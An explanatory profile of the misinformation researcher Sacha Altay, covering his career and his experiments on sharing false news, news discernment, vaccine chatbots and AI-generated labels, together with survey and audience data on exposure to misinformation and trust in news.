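# Sacha Altay: career and research on misinformation, trust and news

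## Training, posts and collaborators

Sacha Altay is an experimental psychologist who studies misinformation, trust in news and social media. He trained in Paris, moved to the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism in Oxford in 2021, and has been a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Zurich since 2023. He publishes as Altay but uses the surname Yesilaltay on his CV. In experiments, surveys and essays, he has argued that people are harder to fool than most commentators assume. He also holds that fears about misinformation, including recent ones about generative AI, go beyond the evidence.

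Many researchers began studying misinformation after 2016. In a January 2026 episode of the *Conspicuous Cognition Podcast* with Altay as guest, the philosopher Dan Williams traced the alarm about it to the Brexit referendum and the first election of Donald Trump, which many people blamed on misinformation. At that time the word mostly meant fabricated news reports. Researchers looked for these and found few, and some responded that the definition had been too narrow. How large the problem appears depends a good deal on how a researcher defines misinformation.

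### Misinformation and news discernment

Altay uses "misinformation" to mean false or misleading information, whether or not the person spreading it intends to deceive. "Disinformation" is the narrower term for information spread with that intent. Kara-Yakoubian (2023), in *New research highlights the misinformation about misinformation research*, reports that Altay and his co-authors chose the broad definition partly because other researchers define misinformation in so many different ways.

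In the interview with Williams, Altay said the strictest way to measure misinformation is to count only news that fact-checkers have rated false or misleading. But fact-checkers cannot check everything, and plenty of misinformation is not news. Many researchers therefore rate sources instead. They score thousands of outlets on their journalistic practices and count everything from the low-scoring ones as misinformation. This covers most of the news people see, but it misclassifies accurate stories from poor outlets and false stories from good ones. Altay granted that the second kind of error matters, because outlets with large audiences and good records are sometimes wrong, and he considers that a bigger problem than fringe sites few people trust.

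Researchers can also define misinformation more broadly to include images, memes and true facts arranged to mislead. Altay expects the share of misinformation would then stay about the same, since the total amount of information counted would also grow, but he called this an empirical question. Williams objected that a definition covering framing and selective emphasis is too broad to be useful for analysis. His objection is reasonable, and it limits what the usual figures can support, because low counts based on fact-checks or source ratings leave out almost all slanted reporting by reputable outlets.

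News discernment is how much more people believe, or share, true news than false news. Someone who believes 70 per cent of the true headlines in a test and 30 per cent of the false ones has a discernment of 40 points. Someone who believes 45 per cent of the true headlines and 5 per cent of the false ones has the same discernment but is much warier of news in general. Researchers measure discernment because a training course that makes people distrust everything will reduce belief in false news, and so will look like a success in a study that tests only false headlines.

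### Paris, 2013 to 2021

According to Yesilaltay's *Curriculum Vitae* of spring 2026, he studied for a bachelor's degree in sociology at Paris Diderot University from 2013 to 2016. His interest in misinformation goes back to those years. He told Kara-Yakoubian that he took up the subject "right after I stopped believing in various conspiracy theories". From 2016 to 2018 he took the Cogmaster, a master's programme in cognitive science at the École normale supérieure (ENS). He was already writing for a general audience by then. The title of one of his 2017 pieces for the magazine *Le Point*, which translates as "Man is not as credulous as people think", shows that he held this view before he began his doctorate or had any data of his own.

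Altay did his doctorate from 2018 to 2021 with Hugo Mercier, a research director at the CNRS, the French national research organisation. Mercier works at the Institut Jean Nicod in Paris, where he studies what reasoning is for and how people evaluate what others tell them. Altay joined Mercier's team, Evolution and Social Cognition, and took from it the idea of open vigilance, which appears in most of his later work.

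The idea is that people weigh messages against what they already know and how far they trust the source. They are open because they would lose a lot by ignoring everyone else, and vigilant because other people can be mistaken or dishonest. Suppose a neighbour says the supermarket is closing early today. You believe her at once because it is plausible, she has just come from there, and she has no reason to lie. If she says that tap water cures diabetes, you do not believe her, and you may take her next piece of news less seriously. To change your mind, she would need a very good argument or the backing of someone whose medical judgement you trust.

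In the interview *Hugo Mercier on why gullibility and misinformation are overrated*, Mercier says dozens of experiments, perhaps hundreds, show that people who hear a good argument, or the word of an authority they trust, nearly always shift in the expected direction, though often by less than one would like. It follows that fooling a whole population is difficult, and also that accurate information will fail with people who distrust its source. Altay has increasingly emphasized the second point. He told Kara-Yakoubian that people are more often "too stubborn" than gullible, and that they trust reliable sources too little.

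People who exercise open vigilance can still hold false beliefs. They will readily accept a false claim that fits what they already think and comes from a source they already like. Altay's central research question, according to the biography on the Reuters Institute's *Dr Sacha Altay* page, is why some false beliefs are widespread even though people have the abilities to resist them.

Altay registered his thesis under the title "La contre-argumentation à l'ère du numérique" (counter-argument in the digital age), according to *YESILALTAY Sacha*, his doctoral student page at the Institut Jean Nicod. On the page, he calls himself "fascinated by apparently irrational beliefs". These details suggest that the thesis began as a project about persuasion, with the work on false news added later. The Agence de l'innovation de défense, the French defence ministry's innovation agency, funded the thesis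 with a grant of 130,000 euros.

He defended his thesis, "Understanding Misinformation and Fighting for Information", on 8 September 2021. The jury consisted of the internet sociologist Dominique Cardon, the political scientist Michael Bang Petersen, the anthropologist Pascal Boyer, Briony Swire-Thompson and Leticia Bode, who both study how corrections work, and his supervisor, Mercier. According to the abstract in ENS's defence notice (2021), the first half of the thesis is about why false news spreads so little, and why some of it spreads anyway. Altay argues that sharing false news damages a person's reputation, but that some stories would be so interesting if true that people pass them on despite their doubts. The second half is about how to get people to accept accurate information, first through small-group discussion of genetically modified food and vaccines, and then through chatbots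 that answer common objections.

Altay wrote in the abstract that fake news is very unlikely to contribute to important political events. That claim depends on other people's research and goes beyond his own experiments, which measured willingness to share headlines, opinions of the people who share them, and changes of attitude after a discussion or a few minutes with a chatbot. He closed with the view that the many people who follow no news and trust no reliable source should worry us more than the few who trust unreliable ones, and this view carried over into his later work.

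In Paris, Altay learned to run online experiments, usually short ones that tested a prediction from evolutionary or social psychology, and made a habit of registering his hypotheses before collecting data. Mercier was his main co-author there and remains a main co-author, on 16 of the 44 peer-reviewed articles in Altay's CV. Anne-Sophie Hacquin worked with both of them on the reputation and chatbot studies.

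Two other collaborations from this period moved away from laboratory-style research. With Manon Berriche, a sociologist, he studied how Facebook users interact with health misinformation compared with ordinary sociable posts. With Mercier and Alberto Acerbi, who studies cultural evolution, he asked whether it is more useful to fight misinformation or to fight for reliable information. Altay, Berriche and Acerbi then wrote a critique of misinformation research, which appeared in 2023, after Altay had left for Oxford. He told Kara-Yakoubian that it came out of annoyance at the gap between alarmist headlines and the far more cautious scientific literature.

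### Oxford, 2021 to 2023

At the Reuters Institute, a research centre on journalism at the University of Oxford, Altay began working with data on a larger scale than in psychology experiments, which typically compare a few hundred or a few thousand volunteers under controlled conditions. He used surveys that repeat the same questions in dozens of countries, and records of which news sites people visit. His main co-authors were Rasmus Kleis Nielsen, then the institute's director, and Richard Fletcher. Altay's CV lists five peer-reviewed articles with both, including a study of where people went for news in the first year of the pandemic and another of the decline in commenting on and sharing news across 46 countries.

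In Paris, Altay had mostly studied what makes people accept or share a claim. After the move, he could work with Nielsen and Fletcher on how much misinformation people encounter and what else they read. Surveys and web records measure this better than experiments can, but they provide weaker evidence about cause and effect.

Waqas Ejaz, another Oxford contact, became a regular co-author on climate misinformation and on fact-checking in Pakistan. Altay also worked with a larger group, including Nielsen and Fletcher, on an experiment on user corrections in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom, and the results were published in 2025. These projects extended his work somewhat beyond Western Europe and the United States, though most of his experimental evidence still comes from those places.

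Altay works on AI with Felix Simon, a communication researcher. In *Misinformation reloaded* (2023), they and Mercier argued that concerns about generative AI and misinformation are overblown. Simon and Altay returned to the question after the 2024 elections in *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025).

### Zurich, from 2023

Altay's post in Zurich is in the Department of Political Science, where he belongs to the Digital Democracy Lab. His publications suggest he was still there in the autumn of 2026. In *Disinformation in practice* (2026), Altay and Grégoire Darcy of the Institut Jean Nicod surveyed 106 French practitioners who work against disinformation. The paper came out on 22 October and lists Altay's affiliation as a Department of Political Science.

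Here he added field experiments to his methods. Participants follow news on their own Instagram or WhatsApp, which lets researchers study its effects in conditions closer to ordinary life than a questionnaire with invented or selected headlines. Emma Hoes and Magdalena Wojcieszak co-authored this work and a follow-up in France and Germany with him. Hoes has also written with him on media literacy tips and on what researchers owe participants they have shown false claims. With Fabrizio Gilardi, he tested how readers react to headlines labeled "AI-generated".

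From 2023 to 2025, Altay supervised Jan Pfänder, a doctoral student at ENS. Together they did a meta-analysis, which pools results from many earlier studies, of experiments on how well people tell true news from false. Altay also lists a paper of his own, on how effective interventions against misinformation are, as under review. He has given talks on that question since 2022.

Altay's experiments in Zurich use the controls he learned in Paris. They usually study ordinary news and the people who do not follow it, a subject he took up in Oxford.

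### Output, grants and public evidence

In the spring of 2026 Yesilaltay counted 44 peer-reviewed articles, 26 of them as first author and four in *Nature Human Behaviour*. He reported more than 3,200 citations and an h-index of 29, meaning that 29 of his publications have at least 29 citations each. He had also reviewed more than 80 articles for journals and written 36 pieces for a wider public.

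The University of Zurich has given him his largest grant, 200,000 euros for 2025 to 2027, to study narratives about new information technologies. The project shifts his focus from misinformation itself to the stories people tell about the technologies they blame for it.

Since 2025 he has had a second affiliation, with the AI & Society Institute in Paris, which ENS, Université Paris Dauphine and Université PSL govern jointly with an association. He is still employed by the University of Zurich, which ENS-PSL's *The AI & Society Institute* page gives as his university. The same page lists Mercier as the institute's scientific director. Since 2023 he has also been a consulting scientist for the International Panel on the Information Environment, a body of researchers that assesses evidence on the subject, and he runs its annual survey of experts.

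French public bodies began asking for his views while he was still a doctoral student. In 2019 he spoke on the psychology of fake news at a public hearing on vaccine hesitancy at the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament. In 2021 he gave evidence on misinformation, social media and democracy to a government commission chaired by the sociologist Gérald Bronner. He spoke to the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine in 2023 about how well interventions work, and in 2026 he addressed the scientific councils of the French medicines agency and the education ministry. That year he also co-wrote, with the psychologist Stephan Lewandowsky and others, *Fractured Reality: How Democracy Can Win the Global Struggle over the Information Space*, a report from the European Union's publications office.

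## Experiments on sharing, persuasion and news use

### The price of sharing false news

Only a small minority of internet users share false news, although invented stories can be far more eye-catching than real ones. In *Why do so few people share fake news?*, Altay, Hacquin and Mercier (2020) proposed that most people avoid sharing false news to protect their reputations. This explanation works only if a source loses trust faster than it can regain it. Otherwise, people could share false stories freely and make up for them by sharing true ones.

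In one experiment, 1,040 Americans read politically neutral stories attributed to an invented source, either a news outlet or an acquaintance called Charlie or Skyler. They read three true stories, three false ones, or three of one kind followed by one of the other. They then rated, on seven-point scales, how reliable the source was and how likely they were to pay attention to it in future. A false story after three true ones lowered trust by 0.98 points, while a true story after three false ones raised it by only 0.30.

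A second experiment, with 1,532 Americans, used stories that favoured either Democrats or Republicans. Readers penalised a source for a false story almost equally whether or not it suited their politics. The source lost 0.95 points when it did and 0.99 when it did not. Politics had more effect on how much a source recovered. A true story regained 0.48 points if it favoured the reader's side, but only 0.06 if it favoured the other. Altay and his co-authors concluded that people are too quick to reject unwelcome information, but not especially quick to accept welcome information.

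The false stories in these experiments were fairly easy to recognise. In a pre-test, people gave them an average accuracy rating of 2.35, against 4.16 for the true ones. A source loses trust only when its audience notices the falsehood, so sharing a plausible false story may not reduce trust. Participants also had only three or four stories on which to base their judgement, and they would presumably be more forgiving of an old friend than of Charlie.

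To test whether people anticipate this damage to their reputation, the same researchers asked 469 online participants how much they would want to be paid for their contacts to see each of 12 false stories: nothing, $10, $100, or $1,000 or more. On average, 66 per cent wanted money for a politically neutral story, 65 per cent for one that suited their politics and 71 per cent for one that did not. Some participants imagined posting the story from their own account, and others an anonymous account showing it to the same contacts. Participants asked for more when their own name was attached. Since a wish not to mislead friends would apply equally in both cases, this suggests that reputation accounts for part of their reluctance. The difference was modest, with a regression coefficient of 0.28 for neutral stories.

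A smaller experiment, with 142 participants, used stories about COVID-19 and included true ones as well as false ones. On average, 71 per cent wanted payment to share a false story, and 57 per cent wanted it to share a true one. Many people, then, would rather not post news at all, and the share wanting payment was about 15 percentage points higher when the story was false. But in the experiment with 12 false stories, the 9 per cent who would post all of them for free from their own account gave 37 per cent of the "free" answers in their group.

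Participants in these experiments did not actually post stories or receive the sums they named, so Altay and colleagues ask readers to treat the results as tentative. If their account is right, false news should do better where people post anonymously, which others could test on real platforms. They note that the Pizzagate and QAnon conspiracy theories first flourished on 4chan, an anonymous forum.

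### Telling true news from false

People can protect their reputations in this way only if they recognise false news. In *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, Pfänder and Altay (2025) pooled the experimental evidence on how well people do this. They included studies in which participants rated the accuracy of both true news and news that fact-checkers had found false. To keep the studies comparable, they also required a neutral control group that had received no warning, training or other treatment. They found 67 articles covering 194,438 participants in 40 countries.

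From each study, Pfänder and Altay calculated discernment and a scepticism bias, which measures whether people lean towards doubt or belief. To get the bias, they took the error on true news, which is the distance between the ratings of true news and the top of the scale, and subtracted the error on false news, which is the distance between the ratings of false news and the bottom. A positive result means that people doubt true news more than they believe false news.

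The following ratings are invented. Anna and Ben each rate two true and two false headlines from 0 (certainly false) to 10 (certainly true).

| Invented example | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings of true headlines | 9 and 7, average 8 | 7 and 5, average 6 |
| Ratings of false headlines | 5 and 3, average 4 | 3 and 1, average 2 |
| Discernment | 8 − 4 = 4 | 6 − 2 = 4 |
| Error on true headlines | 10 − 8 = 2 | 10 − 6 = 4 |
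| Error on false headlines | 4 − 0 = 4 | 2 − 0 = 2 |
| Scepticism bias | 2 − 4 = −2 | 4 − 2 = +2 |

Anna and Ben are equally good at telling true headlines from false ones, but Anna believes too much and Ben doubts too much. Suppose Ben takes a course on spotting fake news and then rates every headline one point lower. His discernment stays at 4, but his scepticism bias doubles.

In the real data, participants rated true news 1.12 standard deviations higher than false news, a large difference, while the scepticism bias was small, at 0.32 standard deviations. Participants rated true news higher in 298 of the 303 comparisons and showed a scepticism bias in 203. Among the 42,074 people for whom Pfänder and Altay had individual ratings, about 80 per cent rated true news higher than false news on average, and 59 per cent showed a scepticism bias.

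Political slant did not measurably change how well people told true news from false, but people were more sceptical of news that favoured the other side. They showed a clear scepticism bias of about 0.58 towards such news, and no reliable bias in either direction towards news that favoured their own side. This fits the earlier finding on reputation, where readers gave almost no credit for a true story that helped their opponents.

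Pfänder and Altay conclude that there may be more to gain from getting people to accept true news than from getting them to reject false news. They add that people come across far more true news than false, so wrongly rejecting true news would harm the accuracy of people's beliefs more than wrongly accepting false news, even if the two errors were equally large.

The finding on discernment is much firmer than the one on scepticism. The scepticism bias was 0.51 in studies with a four-point response scale and close to zero in those with a seven-point scale. It was also larger when researchers showed headlines with a picture, as on Facebook, so some of it may be distrust of social media.

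The choice of headlines matters even more. Most of the researchers took their false news from fact-checking sites such as Snopes or PolitiFact. In three of the papers, with 10,170 American participants, researchers instead collected headlines automatically as news outlets published them. Participants in those studies were worse at telling true news from false and tended to believe too much. Whether people are too sceptical or too credulous therefore depends partly on which news researchers show them. Altay's broader claim that people are too stubborn needs evidence beyond the fact-checked headlines.

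### Chatbots with prepared answers

If people do reject sound information too often, the practical problem is how to persuade them to accept it. Small-group discussion changes more minds than leaflets do, probably because doubters can raise objections and hear replies. But doctors and scientists cannot hold such discussions with millions of people, so Altay and his co-authors tried to reproduce the exchange with a chatbot.

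To find out what people objected to, the researchers first surveyed a representative sample of the French population about their reasons for wanting or refusing a vaccine, and read press articles on common myths, according to The Communication Initiative's *Information Delivered by a Chatbot Has a Positive Impact on COVID-19 Vaccines*. They then wrote the chatbot's answers and had vaccination experts check them. The chatbot held 51 questions and answers in all. Users picked one of six opening questions, such as whether the vaccines were safe, read the answer and chose from a list of follow-up questions. At any point they could click on "Why should I trust you?" to find out who the researchers were and who had paid for the work.

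In late December 2020, Altay, Hacquin, Coralie Chevallier and Mercier randomly assigned 701 French participants either to this chatbot or to a 93-word text on how vaccines work. Of the 338 who used the chatbot, 145 had a positive attitude to the vaccine beforehand and 199 afterwards. The number who said they would refuse it fell from 123 to 99. According to CNRS's *Chatbot for addressing COVID-19 vaccine hesitancy*, changes in the control group were negligible. The effect also held among the third of participants who were initially most hostile. In *Information delivered by a chatbot has a positive impact on COVID-19 vaccines* (2021), the four researchers reported a larger effect on attitudes (0.23) than on intentions (0.12).

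When the researchers surveyed the participants again one to two weeks later, the two groups no longer differed significantly. Altay and his co-authors think it more likely that the gains lasted and the control group caught up, since French media were by then covering the vaccination campaign intensively. But the chatbot users may have returned to their old views before the coverage improved both groups' attitudes. The experiment is good evidence that a few minutes with the chatbot changed what people said straight afterwards, but the data don't show whether that change lasted.

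It also doesn't show whether the chatbot users were persuaded by how much they read, which was far more than 93 words, or by being able to choose what to read. An experiment on genetically modified food, which Altay published with Mercier and four others in 2022, separated these two explanations. According to the summary in Brand and Stafford (2022), *Using dialogues to increase positive attitudes towards COVID-19 vaccines*, the chatbot improved attitudes more than a short description of genetically modified organisms or a statement of the scientific consensus did, but no more than a page that set out all the common objections and replies at once. Participants mostly used the chatbot's menu to pursue their own worries, but having the choice made them no easier to persuade.

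Brand and Stafford reached the same conclusion about vaccines. In May 2021 they recruited 716 British adults who opposed COVID-19 vaccination or were neutral about it, and gave each of them four short dialogues adapted from the French chatbot. Half chose their questions and half got them at random. Across both groups, the share who said they would refuse the vaccine fell from 53 to 44 per cent, and choosing made no difference. The experiment had no control group without dialogues, so some of the change may come from participants guessing what the researchers hoped to see. Still, in both experiments the arguments seem to have caused the change, as open vigilance would predict, and the chat format added little.

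Unlike today's language models, these chatbots did not let users type their own questions and only displayed text that the researchers had already written. Experts could easily check every answer in advance, but the chatbot could not answer objections the researchers had not foreseen. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024) argues that prepared rebuttals may fail against conspiracy theories because believers in the same theory rely on different evidence, whereas a language model can answer the evidence each person brings up. Prepared answers may have been enough for vaccines and genetically modified food because many people share the same few worries about them.

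Ordinary users can also correct misinformation, usually in a sentence or two under someone else's post. In an experiment in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom, published in 2025, Altay and six co-authors found that these short corrections have only small effects.

### News accounts on Instagram and WhatsApp

While in Zurich, Altay tested whether ordinary news has benefits when people see it among the other content on their phones. For *Following news on social media boosts knowledge, belief accuracy and trust* (2025), Altay, Hoes and Wojcieszak asked 3,395 people in France and Germany to follow two accounts on Instagram or WhatsApp for two weeks and turn on notifications. One group followed news organisations. The control group followed accounts about cooking, cinema or art, so both groups received new posts and alerts and only the content differed.

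By the end of the experiment, those who followed the news knew more about current affairs, although they did not feel better informed. They had heard of more true news stories, were better at telling true stories from false ones, and trusted the news more. In Altay's account, the last two results are connected, because a person who trusts reliable news a little more will also reject less of it. The experiment had no significant effect on hostility between political camps or on people's sense that they could influence politics.

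In posts about the study, Altay (2025) reported larger effects among participants who fully followed both instructions. Larger effects would be expected if the news caused the gains. But those participants chose to comply and may have been more conscientious or curious to begin with, so comparing the full groups, regardless of compliance, is safer.

Wojcieszak said in UC Davis' *Does Following News on Social Media Help People Tell Fact from Fiction?* that the result calls into question some platforms' decisions to show users less news. Participants did not spend less time on the apps, according to UC Davis' *Mainstream News in Your Feed Sharpens Fact-Checking Skills*, though platforms might worry that news drives people away. The experiment does not show how many people would follow a news account without a researcher asking them to.

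Yesilaltay also lists *News Informs and Boosts Discernment*, a second 2025 paper by the same three researchers. Its subtitle describes it as a replication in France and Germany, and its title indicates that it too found that news informs people and improves their discernment. The Instagram and WhatsApp experiment took place in the same two countries, so the paper does not extend the finding to places where the press is weaker or less free.

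Work by others gives the result some independent support. In an experiment by Dominique Wirz (2026), which the Social Science Research Council lists, 350 participants followed an Instagram account for a week, and those who saw its news stories knew more about current affairs than a control group. In *Ad-based social media interventions increase belief accuracy* (2026), Wertz, Babińska and colleagues, including Wojcieszak, bought Instagram advertisements to show verified information to people who do not use news. They ran 48 field tests on subjects such as climate change and election integrity, and found that the advertisements made people's beliefs more accurate. These were quasi-experiments, so they offer weaker evidence of cause than the two-week study.

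### Headlines labelled as AI-generated

In 2024 Altay and Gilardi published an experiment in *PNAS Nexus* on the effect of labelling headlines "AI-generated". The label made readers more sceptical of headlines, even those that were true or written by humans, because readers took it to mean that an AI system had done all the work.

That assumption is often wrong. A journalist may use AI to translate a report or shorten a headline and still check every word. If a platform gives this work the same label as a story made entirely by AI, it penalizes accurate journalism for using AI in a way that did no harm. Labels that specify what the AI did might avoid this problem.

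### What such experiments can establish

The researchers assigned people to conditions at random in all of these experiments except the quasi-experiments with advertisements. With enough participants, the groups differ only in what the researchers gave them, so the researchers know what caused a difference in the results. This is the main reason to take the findings on reputation, arguments and news seriously.

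Participants in Altay's experiments differ from the general population. He recruited for the reputation experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk and Prolific, where people complete short tasks for small payments, in this case 30 US cents or 20 British pence. CNRS notes that participants in the French vaccine study were younger and more educated than the population. Altay worries most about people who follow no news and trust no reliable source, and they are probably among the least likely to sign up for a university study. The effects on them could be smaller, or could be larger because they have more to learn.

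Most of the outcomes are also self-reported. The vaccine study recorded intentions, and some of those who changed their minds in December 2020 may never have booked an appointment. The Instagram and WhatsApp experiment avoids part of this problem because people can't inflate their score on a current affairs test as easily as they can overstate their plans.

Short duration is the hardest limitation to overcome. People can learn some news in two weeks, but political hostility builds up over years, so finding no effect on it after two weeks is weak evidence that news makes no difference. Longer experiments are possible when platforms cooperate. In *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (2026), researchers cut what consenting users saw from untrustworthy sources by about 70 per cent for several months around the US election, and found no measurable effect on attitudes. Altay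 would have predicted this result. However, the average user already saw little of this material, and an experiment on average users may miss its effects on the few who see a great deal.

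## Surveys and audience data on exposure, trust and concern

### Visits to news sites during the pandemic

In 2020 the World Health Organization warned of an "infodemic", a flood of information about COVID-19, some of it unreliable. Some psychologists who study rumour had long argued that frightened people fall back on unverified stories. Other researchers expected people to turn to established news media if they had access to them and trusted them. In *Quantifying the “infodemic”*, Altay, Nielsen and Fletcher (2022) tested these predictions on an estimated 905 billion visits to news sites and 54 billion Facebook engagements (reactions, shares and comments). The data covered the United States, the United Kingdom, France and Germany from 2017 to 2021.

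They separated reliable outlets from unreliable ones using ratings from NewsGuard, a company whose journalists score outlets from 0 to 100 on nine criteria, such as whether an outlet repeatedly publishes false content. NewsGuard calls outlets with a score of 60 or lower "generally untrustworthy". The visit figures came from the audience measurement company Comscore, and the Facebook figures from CrowdTangle, a tool that Facebook owned. The table gives the results for 2020, but the figures for German visits only run up to August.

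| Share in 2020 (per cent) | US | UK | France | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits: untrustworthy outlets | 3.4 | 0.1 | 4.6 | 1.1 |
| Visits: outlets repeatedly publishing false content | 0.9 | 0.02 | 3.2 | 1.1 |
| Facebook engagement: untrustworthy outlets | 20.3 | 2.1 | 24.8 | 8.7 |
| Facebook engagement: outlets repeatedly publishing false content | 5.8 | 0.9 | 12.0 | 8.4 |

Averaged across countries, untrustworthy outlets received 2.3 per cent of visits and 14.0 per cent of Facebook engagement. Each country counts equally in these averages, although the United States produced more than four-fifths of the engagement. If all engagement is pooled, untrustworthy outlets' share on Facebook is about 19 per cent.

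General trust in the media does not explain the differences between countries. In 2020, only 29 per cent of people in the UK said they could trust the news most of the time, close to 28 per cent in the US and far below 45 per cent in Germany, yet untrustworthy outlets did worst in the UK. The BBC is probably part of the reason, since it received almost a third of all British visits.

Visits to news sites rose by 22 per cent in 2020, and Altay and colleagues concluded that trustworthy outlets gained the most from the increase. This is clear in the UK and France, where visits to trustworthy outlets grew by 25 and 28 per cent and visits to untrustworthy ones did not grow significantly. The result is less clear in the US. In the statistical model, trustworthy outlets also gained more there, but the model counts each outlet as one case, whatever its size. Total American visits grew by 32 per cent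 for untrustworthy outlets and 24 per cent for trustworthy ones, while Facebook engagement grew by 51 and 25 per cent respectively. Untrustworthy outlets' share of visits rose only from 3.2 to 3.4 per cent, but their share of Facebook engagement rose from 17.4 to 20.3 per cent.

### What the counts leave out

The share of American visits that went to untrustworthy outlets depends heavily on NewsGuard's threshold for trustworthiness. Fox News scored 69.5, so it counts as trustworthy. From 2017 to 2021 it received 4.9 per cent of American visits, more than all the untrustworthy outlets combined. A threshold of 70 would therefore more than double the untrustworthy share.

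Counting by site also treats every story from a trustworthy outlet as reliable. About 98 per cent of visits went to trustworthy outlets. If one in forty of those visits led to a misleading story, these outlets would have accounted for more visits to misleading stories than the untrustworthy sites, even if everything on the untrustworthy sites was false. The data don't show whether the real figure is higher or lower than one in forty.

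The study left out personal posts, group discussions, memes, and politicians' speeches and posts, and it had no access to private messages. It counted visits to a reputable newspaper's story as visits to a trustworthy source, even if the story repeated a politician's false claim. CrowdTangle gave no access to pages that Facebook had banned, so the Facebook figures are probably too low. National averages are also of little use for understanding the minority who read a lot of untrustworthy news.

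Researchers who check individual posts get higher numbers. The fact-checking organisation Science Feedback draws random samples of posts on selected topics of public interest, gives more weight to posts that more people saw, and has professional fact-checkers judge them. In its *SIMODS Report 2* (2026), about 25 per cent of such posts on TikTok were false or misleading, compared with 15 per cent on Facebook, 12 per cent on YouTube and 1 per cent on LinkedIn. TikTok's figure was about 20 per cent in the first round, reported in *What our first measurement says about disinformation on major platforms in Europe*. In Undark's *Is the Misinformation Crisis Overblown?* (2024), the psychologist Sander van der Linden estimated that perhaps 20 or 30 per cent of what people see in their feeds is misleading health content.

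These percentages do not contradict Altay's because they measure different things. Science Feedback's figure is a share of posts on chosen topics, and contested topics attract more falsehood than football or the weather. Most of what people see online is not about such topics. Altay, Berriche and Acerbi argue in *Misinformation on Misinformation* that the internet is full of memes and entertainment, with little news of any kind. Still, posts about vaccines or migration are a better guide to the quality of information on those subjects than a share of all visits to news sites.

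### News use and false beliefs

Website visits show what people opened but not what they believed afterwards. Even reputable media might spread false claims by reporting on them. For *News can help* (2023), Altay, Nielsen and Fletcher surveyed 4,732 people in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom in January 2022 and again in February. They asked about news habits and false claims about COVID-19 to see whether people who used more news became aware of more of these claims and came to believe more of them.

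According to the Reuters Institute's *Can news help?*, news users in two of the three countries became aware of more false claims but not more likely to believe them. In one country, news use clearly weakened belief in false claims. The results varied by outlet and whether people got their news online or offline. Most uses of digital platforms had no significant effect on awareness or belief.

Surveying the same people twice is better than surveying them once because the researchers can account for what each person believed at the start. This design does not rule out other differences between people who follow the news and people who don't, and by early 2022 most people had probably made up their minds about the virus. The later experiment on Instagram and WhatsApp is stronger evidence of cause, but the panel study has the advantage of covering Brazil and India. FORRT's *The impact of news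 media and digital platform use*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists Altay's 2025 study in France and Germany as a successful replication of the panel study.

### A model of what to fight for

If misinformation is a small part of the news and reliable news benefits people, promoting reliable news may be better than fighting misinformation. Acerbi, Altay and Mercier (2022) built a simulation to compare the two in *Fighting misinformation or fighting for information?*. Its three main inputs are that misinformation makes up 5 per cent of news, that people accept 60 per cent of the reliable news they see, and that they accept 30 per cent of the misinformation. The 5 per cent comes from studies that count misinformation by site, which leaves gaps. The acceptance rates come from experiments in which people judged true and fake headlines.

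The model's "global information score" is the number of reliable items people accept minus the number of false or misleading items they accept, expressed as a percentage of all items. For example, someone who sees 100 items accepts 57 of the 95 reliable ones and, on average, 1.5 of the five pieces of misinformation. The score is 57 minus 1.5, or 55.5.

| Per 100 news items | Reliable items accepted | Misinformation accepted | Score |
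|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 57.00 | 1.5 | 55.50 |
| Nobody accepts any misinformation | 57.00 | 0 | 57.00 |
| Acceptance of reliable news rises to 61 per cent | 57.95 | 1.5 | 56.45 |
| Acceptance of reliable news rises to 62 per cent | 58.90 | 1.5 | 57.40 |

Fighting misinformation can gain at most 1.5 points, because people accept so little of it. Each extra percentage point of acceptance of reliable news applies to 95 items and adds 0.95 points. An increase of about 1.6 percentage points therefore does as much as persuading everyone to reject all misinformation. Acerbi and colleagues write that one percentage point is enough, but with their inputs that is true only if misinformation makes up about 3 per cent of news or less. This small error does not undermine their argument.

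The argument also holds under fairly large changes to the inputs. If people accepted 90 per cent of misinformation instead of 30, reliable news would need a gain of 4.7 points. If misinformation made up a quarter of all news, the required gain would be 10 points. These gains are no longer tiny, but they are imaginable.

The result depends most on the assumption that accepting one piece of misinformation does exactly as much harm as accepting one reliable story does good. If the harm were ten times as great, acceptance of reliable news would have to rise from 60 to about 76 per cent to make up for it. If it were more than about 25 times as great, even accepting every reliable story they saw would not be enough for people to make up for it. A false claim that leads someone to refuse cancer treatment could easily do more than 25 times as much harm as an accurate report on a by-election does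 good.

Acerbi and his co-authors answer this in two ways. First, they say a reliable story could counter any piece of misinformation, so accepting a very valuable correction would balance accepting a very harmful falsehood. This works for corrections, but few reliable stories are corrections, and the model gives all reliable stories the same weight. Second, they say much misinformation seems to have minimal effects, even when it looks dangerous. This answer is better, but it relies on outside evidence, and the model can't be used to determine how harmful misinformation is.

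The simulation also sets misinformation at about 5 per cent of the news each of its 1,000 simulated people sees, although they see different amounts of news. For someone whose news is half misinformation, acceptance of reliable news would have to rise by 30 points to have the same effect as rejecting all of the misinformation. Work against misinformation may therefore make more sense for small groups with very poor sources than for the public as a whole.

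In one extension of the model, accepting misinformation makes people more likely to reject reliable news. Reliable news kept its advantage even when this effect was 100 times as strong as the opposite one, in which accepting reliable news makes people more likely to reject misinformation. It was sensible to include this effect. Yesilaltay's CV lists a 2024 study with Benjamin Lyons and Ariana Modirrousta-Galian titled "Exposure to Higher Rates of False News Erodes Media Trust and Fuels Overconfidence".

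Acerbi and colleagues want existing work against misinformation to continue, since they think it is part of the reason misinformation is rare. They argue only that more of any additional effort should go into increasing trust in reliable sources. Their model leaves out the resources a one-point gain would require and whether anyone knows how to achieve it. Acerbi and colleagues cite some encouraging experiments, such as those with boxes that explain how journalists covered a story, but labels on the credibility of sources gave inconsistent results. Meanwhile, trust in news has fallen to a ten-year low, according to the University of Oxford (2026), although people still largely trust the news providers they know best.

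### Who worries, and whom people trust

If exposure to misinformation is as low as Altay thinks, the widespread alarm about it needs explaining. He and Acerbi gave their explanation in the title of a 2023 paper, *People believe misinformation is a threat because they assume others are gullible*. They drew on the third-person effect, the tendency to think that media influence other people more than oneself. A man who laughs at a fake video of a politician may still worry about the election because he assumes that millions of other voters will believe it.

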